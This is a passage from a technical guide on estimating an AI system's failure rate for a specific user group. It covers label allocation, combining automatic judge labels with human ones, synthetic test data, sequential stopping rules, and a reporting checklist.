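The formula uses failure rates that the evaluator doesn't yet know. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, suggests estimating the standard deviations from a small pilot, then dividing the remaining budget by Neyman allocation. *TS-Neyman* (2026) updates the allocation as labels arrive. A pilot can miss rare failures. Fifty ordinary prompts contain no failure 60% of the time, and the formula would then give no further labels to the context that needs the most. Adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary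 success to each context's count prevents this.

An automatic judge's scores can also suggest where outcomes vary, but they can mislead when the judge is overconfident. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had checked against the cited evidence. Using the judge's scores to allocate human labels reduced the mean squared error for 13 systems, by as much as 50%, but raised it by 72% for one. In that case, the judge gave near-certain scores to a set of answers of which people accepted only 77%, so the rule cut that set's labels from 25 to five.

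Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) got more consistent results with a cautious version in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*. They asked a smaller model each question ten times and used the disagreement among its answers to guess where a larger model's results would vary. Their method needed 22.9% fewer labels than random sampling on average. It adds 0.75 to every estimated standard deviation, which keeps the allocation fairly close to proportional because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 0.5.

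### More labels, a better target mix or a larger anchor sample

Suppose the evaluator has the full pool but knows the target mix only from 100 unlabelled interactions. The table compares three ways to collect more data. The last row uses the anchor sample alone, and the others use the weighted estimate.

| What the evaluator adds | Root mean squared error if the true rate is 2.3% (points) | If the true rate is 3.3% |
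|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.54 | 1.14 |
| 1,000 labels on ordinary and sensitive test prompts | 0.49 | 1.11 |
| 400 unlabelled interactions from the group | 0.38 | 1.07 |
| 340 labelled interactions from the group, for an anchor sample of 400 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

When the group doesn't differ from other users, 400 unlabelled interactions help more than 1,000 labels, because most of the error comes from uncertainty about the share of adversarial prompts. When the group's true rate is 3.3%, neither helps much, because neither reduces the error from the residual group difference of 1 point.

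Labels on other people's prompts measure $f(x)$, and unlabelled interactions measure $p_g(x)$. The residual group difference also depends on $f_g(x)$, which can be measured only with outcomes from the group's real use. The 340 extra anchor interactions also improve the estimate of the target mix. If the group turned out not to differ, the evaluator could return to the weighted estimate, whose error would now be about 0.39.

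An anchor sample can be stratified by prompt type. If the evaluator has thousands of unlabelled interactions from the group, they can label 400 of them, split 62%, 31% and 7% across the three types, and weight the results back to the target mix. At a true failure rate of 2.3%, this lowers the standard error from 0.75 to 0.64 percentage points, about the same as a simple random sample of 550 labels would give.

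If the pool is missing a context, data from that context usually improves the estimate most. In the earlier Swahili example, the group's failure rate could lie anywhere in a 5-point range because the pool had no Swahili data. Labelling 50 Swahili interactions would replace that range with a standard error of about 0.2 points, if 10% of Swahili interactions fail.

### Correcting automatic labels with human ones

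Human labels are expensive, while a judge can label every interaction the evaluator has. Prediction-powered inference uses both. The judge labels all *N* interactions, people label a random *n* of them, and the estimate is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{human}} y_i + \lambda\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} j_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{human}} j_i\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is the human label, $j_i$ is the judge's label, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the judge's labels. If the judge flags fewer failures in the human-labelled sample than in the whole set, the sample probably has a lower failure rate than the whole set, and the bracketed term raises the estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even when the judge is biased, because the bracketed term averages zero. With $\lambda = 1$,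 the estimate has the same form as the doubly robust estimate, with the judge as the outcome model.

The best $\lambda$ is the covariance of the human and judge labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels. When *N* is large, this choice multiplies the estimate's variance by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and judge labels. Suppose we have 10,000 of the target group's interactions, 400 human labels, and the earlier judge, which catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good replies.

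| How the evaluator uses 400 human labels | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Random sample, human labels only | 0.75 |
| Random sample, judge at full strength ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.73 |
| Random sample, judge at the best strength ($\lambda = 0.51$) | 0.56 |
| 120 flagged and 280 unflagged replies, weighted back | 0.35 |

Using the judge at full strength hardly helps, because its false alarms are nearly as common as real failures. If it wrongly flagged only 0.5% of good replies, the error at the best $\lambda$ would fall to 0.42.

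The method in the last row uses the judge only to choose which replies people read, and it does better than any value of $\lambda$. But only about one unflagged reply in 400 is a failure, so about half the time the 280 unflagged replies contain none. When that happens, the estimate leaves out every failure the judge missed, and the usual interval is too narrow.

Liu, Zou and colleagues found the same order of importance in real evaluations. On three sets of human preferences, sampling at random within groups of similar judge scores gave a clearly lower error than ignoring the scores. Across those sets and the 19 question-answering systems, even the best linear correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. They recommend starting with proportional sampling within score groups and a plain average of the human labels in each. When they reused pilot labels to set the allocation,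 the 95% intervals for the question-answering systems contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

Choosing $\lambda$ from very few labels adds error. Emmenegger and colleagues studied whether three chatbots changed their answers about the 2024 US election when users stated a race or a party. They had 72 comparisons with 40 human-labelled items each. In tests with known answers, choosing $\lambda$ from so few labels made the intervals too narrow, and fixing it at 1 improved coverage. Fixing $\lambda$ at 1 would lose nearly all the gain in the running example, so an evaluator would do better to set it in advance using labels from other groups.

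Other methods gain precision by assuming more about the judge:

- Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges suggested by the human labels. This can add some bias but reduces variance. A version with separate error rates for each level of judge confidence had up to 30% lower squared error than the best alternative, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.
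- *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) estimates how likely each outcome is given the models' scores, then applies this to each group's unlabelled records. On hospital data it cut the error, compared with labelled data alone, by factors of 5.3 for groups defined by sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age. If the same score means a different risk in one group, that group's estimate will be biased.

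Zhang and colleagues report the largest gains. They estimated how three models' accuracy varied with difficulty or question length on eight benchmarks, using 50 to 200 correct labels and several signals from a judge model. On average, their method's squared error was 5.5 times lower than that of estimates from the labels alone, while two adapted prediction-powered methods did worse than the labels alone. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was much stronger than the models it judged, which included Claude Haiku 3 and Ministral 3B. An evaluator testing a frontier model would probably see smaller gains, because no judge is that much stronger than the model being tested.

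### Synthetic test data

A developer with six records from a group could generate artificial ones. van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) do this for tables of personal data in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* They train a generative model on the whole test set, use it to produce many artificial records for the small group, and measure the system's performance on those. The generative model can learn patterns from everyone's data, such as how age relates to income, and use them where the group's own data is thin. In their experiments, the artificial records gave more accurate estimates for minority groups than the real test data alone.

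Simulating a new population borrows from other groups, and it fails for the same reason that weighting does. It changes the distribution of chosen features and assumes that everything else depends on them as before. Suppose the target group's true rate is 4.6%, but the generator was trained almost entirely on other people's records, which imply 2.3%. With 100,000 synthetic records, the estimate would have a standard error of 0.05 percentage points and still be about 2.3 points too low.

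van Breugel and colleagues measure the generator's uncertainty by training several generators and comparing their results. This detects unstable training, but generators that learn from the same records can all miss the same group difference.

Synthetic prompts for a chatbot are less risky if the real system answers them and people label the answers, since only the prompts are then artificial. They can reasonably fill a missing context such as Swahili. But when a language model is told to write like a 14-year-old, the result may differ from how real 14-year-olds write, so these records belong in the pool rather than the anchor sample.

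### One overall result or one for every subject

The number of labels an evaluator needs can depend far more on the guarantee they want than on how they allocate the labels. In a September 2026 study, Hait replayed published results for 15 language models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions in 57 subjects. Hait defined three target mixes: equal weight for every subject, weight in proportion to the number of questions, and double weight for 23 scientific and quantitative subjects.

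All 15 models ranked in the same order under all three. Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first, with 79.7%, 79.6% and 77.6%. Hait then measured how many questions an evaluator would need to ask the top two models before concluding that the first was better.

| Target mix | Gap between the top two models (points) | Questions needed, one overall result | Questions needed, with intervals for all 57 subjects |
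|---|---|---|---|
| Equal subjects | 9.8 | 305 | 30,385 |
| By number of questions | 10.7 | 305 | 23,985 |
| Science emphasised | 10.5 | 305 | 27,585 |

These figures are medians. In the design that needs less data, which Hait calls pooled, the evaluator draws questions from the target mix and keeps one running result. This pooled design is different from the pooled estimate in earlier sections. In the stratified design, the evaluator keeps a separate interval for each subject, and all 57 intervals must contain their true values at once.

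Within the stratified design, the best way to allocate labels depended on the target mix. When subjects were weighted by their number of questions, sampling them in proportion to those weights needed 23% fewer questions than sampling all subjects equally. When subjects are weighted equally, the two sampling methods are nearly the same.

The hundredfold difference overstates how much more data stratifying requires, because Hait notes that sharper methods exist for a stratified sample when only the overall result matters, and the study doesn't test them. Still, an evaluator who wants one group's failure rate shouldn't collect the extra data needed for a guarantee about every topic.

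Several groups can share one set of test labels if the AI's failure rate in each context is the same for all of them. Hait's rule samples each context in proportion to its largest share in any group. For the target group and the earlier group whose use is 90% ordinary and 10% sensitive, the sampling ratio is 90 to 18 to 2, and no record's weight exceeds 1.1 for either group. The weights get larger as the groups' uses differ more.

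### Stopping early

With ordinary confidence intervals, checking the results after every batch and stopping once they look conclusive causes false findings, because each check is another chance to mistake noise for a real difference. In Hait's simulation of two equally good systems, repeated checks led to the false conclusion that the first was better 16.4% of the time, while a single planned check would have done so 2.5% of the time.

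One remedy is to keep a running score whose false-alarm rate stays within its limit however often the evaluator checks it. Suppose the evaluator wants to show that the group's failure rate is below 5%, using random interactions from the group. The score starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, and each failure multiplies it by 0.02/0.05, or 0.4. Each factor is the probability of that outcome at a 2% failure rate divided by its probability at a 5% rate.

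If the true rate is 5% or more, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check the score after every interaction and stop when it reaches 20. Reaching 20 takes 97 interactions if none fail, and each failure adds about 30 more. At the true rate of 2.3%, it takes about 320 interactions on average. A fixed sample of 320 would give a conclusive answer about 80% of the time.

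The earlier test with 59 interactions is shorter, but a single failure ends it. The running score tends to shrink if the true rate is above about 3.3%, so the evaluator should set a maximum sample size and accept that the answer may be "not shown".

When an evaluator stops testing because results look good, the observed failure rate tends to be too low. To report a rate, the evaluator needs a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with 95% probability. These intervals are wider than ordinary confidence intervals.

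Evaluators can also change the allocation as they go, as long as each choice depends only on earlier results and every context in the target mix keeps getting some labels. But the best allocation for an early decision may not be Neyman's. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) shows that Neyman allocation can give few labels to the prompts that most limit how fast the evidence builds up.

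### A procedure to follow

1. Define the group, the failure and the unit of counting, and write down the decision that depends on the rate.
2. Take a random sample of the group's unlabelled interactions, estimate the target mix, and list the contexts that the pool lacks.
3. Keep only sources that recorded every attempt. Use incident reports to find kinds of failure to test for.
4. Have people relabel some records from every source, under the group's own definition of failure.
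5. Compute the weighted estimate, and work out how much of its error comes from each context's labels and how much from the target mix.
6. Label an anchor sample, using prompt type and judge scores to choose the interactions and recording each one's chance of selection.
7. Combine the anchor and weighted estimates with a weight based on how much other groups differ, chosen before seeing this group's result.
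8. Spend the remaining budget on the largest source of error. If the anchor sample is too small to rule out a group difference that would change the decision, enlarge it first.
9. Stop at a size or by a rule fixed in advance.

### What to report

- the definition of failure, the population the rate describes, and the dates of the data
- the pooled, weighted, split and combined estimates, side by side
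- records and failures in each context, for each source and for the anchor sample
- where the target mix came from, and the share of the group's use that the pool doesn't cover
- the largest weight and the effective sample size
- the judge's error rates, and how many human labels they rest on
- the interval, the method behind it, and whether it allows for errors in the mix and the labels
- how many times more often than the estimate the group would have to fail before the decision changed
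- every group examined, including those with unremarkable results
- the stopping rule and the number of times anyone looked
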